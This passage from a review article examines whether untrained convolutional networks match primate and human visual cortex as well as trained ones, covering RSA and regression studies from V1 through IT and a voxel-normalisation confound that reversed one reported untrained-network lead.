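Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare networks with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex responses of 15 adults to 92 images. They tested the standard AlexNet and a variant that removes colour, sharpens edges with a fixed filter and uses batch normalization. The untrained variant matched IT better overall than the trained standard AlexNet.

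Training improved the standard AlexNet's match with IT in every layer but the first, but it worsened the variant's match in most of the convolutional layers, whether or not the training used labels. The variant's result therefore doesn't hold for convolutional networks in general. The untrained variant also benefited from its hand-designed edge filter, though Truzzi and Cusack doubt that this filter explains the result, because an earlier study had found that edge detectors alone match IT much less well than AlexNet. No network, trained or untrained, reached the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings.

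### Widening untrained networks

Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner made a more systematic case in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). They built untrained versions of convolutional networks, fully connected networks and transformers, made them wider, and used regression to predict responses in the visual cortex of monkeys and people. Widening greatly improved the convolutional networks' predictions, and the best of these networks rivalled trained ones. It did little for the other two designs, or for convolutional networks with particular components disabled.

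They explain the result by the combined effect of two changes in dimensionality. Pooling compresses the image over space, and extra channels expand the set of features. For example, a layer with 100 channels on a 56×56 grid holds 313,600 numbers. A layer with 6,400 channels on a 7×7 grid holds the same number, but it describes each region of the image by 64 times as many random patterns and keeps much less detail about where they occur. This gives the regression a rich set of features that tolerate small movements, as many neurons in later visual areas do. A random unit in a fully connected network mixes pixels from the whole image, so adding more such units probably helps the regression little.

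Wider networks also give the regression more weights to fit, which alone could raise the score. The fully connected networks and transformers are a good control for this, because they also became wider but gained little. The study is strong evidence for reading (a). The whole system still involves learning, however, because the regression learns from brain recordings which random features to use.

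*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* evolves convolutional architectures to resemble the brain. With random weights, the evolved networks score higher than pretrained classifiers on both regression and RSA. Like other searches over wiring, this selection is a form of learning, in this case from brain data.

### An untrained lead in V1

In April 2026, Nils Leutenegger, in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared four ways of training one small convolutional network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. One was ordinary backpropagation. Feedback alignment sends the error signal back through fixed random weights. Predictive coding adjusts each layer to reduce its local prediction errors, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes a weight according to which of the two connected units fires first. Leutenegger then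 used RSA to compare these networks and an untrained one with fMRI recordings of three people who had viewed 720 photographs of objects:

| Network | V1 | LOC | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.053 | −0.003 | 10.0% |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 0.027 | 0.004 | 57.4% |
| Backpropagation | 0.022 | 0.008 | 75.0% |
| Predictive coding | 0.012 | 0.004 | 56.7% |
| Feedback alignment | 0.009 | 0.004 | 38.8% |

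The network that best matches V1 classifies pictures at chance, so similarity to the brain does not imply accuracy at a task. The ranking is different in LOC, where training with backpropagation gives a small but statistically significant advantage over no training.

All of these scores are tiny. A rank correlation of 0.053 means that the network's ordering of image pairs accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in the brain's ordering. One reason is noise, since each person saw each picture only once. One person's V1 pattern of similarities correlates at 0.051 with the average of the other two. But the untrained network's score would be unimpressive even without this noise, because comparing images by their average brightness alone scores 0.054.

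The result also depends on image resolution. The networks were trained on pictures 32 pixels wide, but Leutenegger had tested them on the photographs at 224 pixels. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), he repeated the comparison at six resolutions. At 32 pixels, the untrained network scored 0.045 and the one trained by backpropagation scored 0.046. The gap grew steadily to 0.030 at 224 pixels, mostly because the trained network's score fell. Photographs shrunk to 32 pixels and enlarged again produced a similar gap, so finer image detail was not the cause.

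### How normalisation reversed the result

Leutenegger has since traced the lead to a choice in how he prepared the data, and has added notes to both papers saying that their V1 results are not robust. His November study, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), points out that some voxels respond more strongly than others to every image. This shared profile doesn't reflect how images differ, but it affects the correlation between the voxel responses to them.

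For example, three voxels might have a profile of 0, 5 and 10 that is common to two images. One image changes these values by +1, −2 and +1, and the other by −1, +2 and −1. The changes are exact opposites, so their correlation is −1. The full patterns, which include the profile, are (1, 3, 11) and (−1, 7, 9), and their correlation is 0.79.

Researchers can remove the profile by standardising each voxel's responses within a recording session. Leutenegger had instead standardised them over all sessions. The 720 photographs came from a single session for each person, so that session's own profile remained. He tested each option on the original dataset, THINGS, and on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has eight people. The numbers are the untrained network's V1 score minus the trained one's:

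| Treatment of the responses | THINGS | Natural Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Not standardised | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Standardised over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Standardised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

If the profile is left in, RSA mostly reflects how strongly each image drives V1 as a whole, which depends on the image's contrast. The untrained network's similarities also depend heavily on overall response strength, more than the trained network's do, so they match V1's similarities better. When Leutenegger removed this component from both the V1 and network responses in the Natural Scenes data, the untrained network went from leading the trained one by 0.116 to trailing it by 0.009.

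Regression doesn't have this problem, because the constant $b$ absorbs each voxel's average response. With regression, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one in both datasets. In the Natural Scenes data, with the first layer's activity averaged over a 4×4 grid, the trained network scored 0.395 and the untrained one 0.342. A baseline that used only the brightness and contrast of each grid cell scored higher than both, at 0.417, with 32 numbers per image compared with 512 for each network.

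In the THINGS data, the untrained network still leads by 0.023 when RSA uses Euclidean distance. A shared profile can't affect that distance, so it can't explain the lead, which doesn't appear in the Natural Scenes data.

These findings mean the April result is no longer evidence for architecture over training, but they don't refute Kazemian and colleagues, whose evidence came from regression on much wider networks. Leutenegger's first layer had only 32 channels. Other work also suggests that training adds little in V1. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports only a modest gain from supervised training over random weights, and finds that hand-designed filters do substantially better than learned ones. Another group used regression to predict V1 responses in monkeys and people from VGG16, a deep convolutional network, and found that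 random filters did about as well as trained ones. The activation function made a clear difference in their random networks, and those that used $\max(0,x)$ followed by pooling predicted V1 best.

### Training matters more in later areas

V2 already shows a larger effect of training. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, used artificial textures and noise images with the same mix of spatial frequencies. They measured each unit's preference for texture by

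$$M = \frac{r_{\text{texture}} - r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{texture}} + r_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $r$ is the unit's response. A unit that responds at 3 to a texture and 2 to the matching noise has an index of 0.2. In recordings from monkeys, the average is about 0 in V1 and 0.12 in V2. These are the averages for the first two layers of AlexNet:

| Weights | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
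| Both layers trained | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Second layer random | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Both layers random | −0.02 | 0.01 |

After training, the second layer is sensitive to texture, as V2 is, though somewhat more strongly. This sensitivity almost disappears when both layers have random weights, although the architecture is the same. The journal version, *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* (2020), likewise found that random weights reduced the network's fit to the V2 recordings.

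The need for training is even clearer in IT. The group that found no advantage for trained filters in V1 did find one in monkey IT. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, compared nine architectures with human IT and found that the networks matched it well only after they were trained and their features were reweighted to fit the brain data. These results make Truzzi and Cusack's untrained variant look like an exception.

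The amount and kind of training data matter too. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers that differed in size, amount of training and type of image. The largest models, trained on the most images of the kind people see, resembled the brain best. During training, the models came to resemble early sensory areas first, and needed far more data to resemble later ones. However, EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), a summary of a scaling study, reports that larger scale keeps improving the match with behaviour while the match with neural recordings levels off.

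Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 models with human visual cortex in 2024, mostly to learn which differences between trained models matter. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the brain about equally well with other factors held constant, and the images used for training had the largest and most consistent effect. This is compatible with Kazemian and colleagues' result, since training could remove a difference that exists between untrained networks. Chen and Bonner found evidence of such convergence in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025). Networks with very different designs learned a common set of features, and these features most resembled the brain.

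Equal scores could also mean that the measures fail to distinguish between different models. Conwell and colleagues found that many models predicted the brain equally well despite clear differences in their internal representations, and they suspect that the standard ways of linking models to brains are too flexible. A regression that can reweight thousands of features may fit brain data well using several quite different networks, including some with random features.
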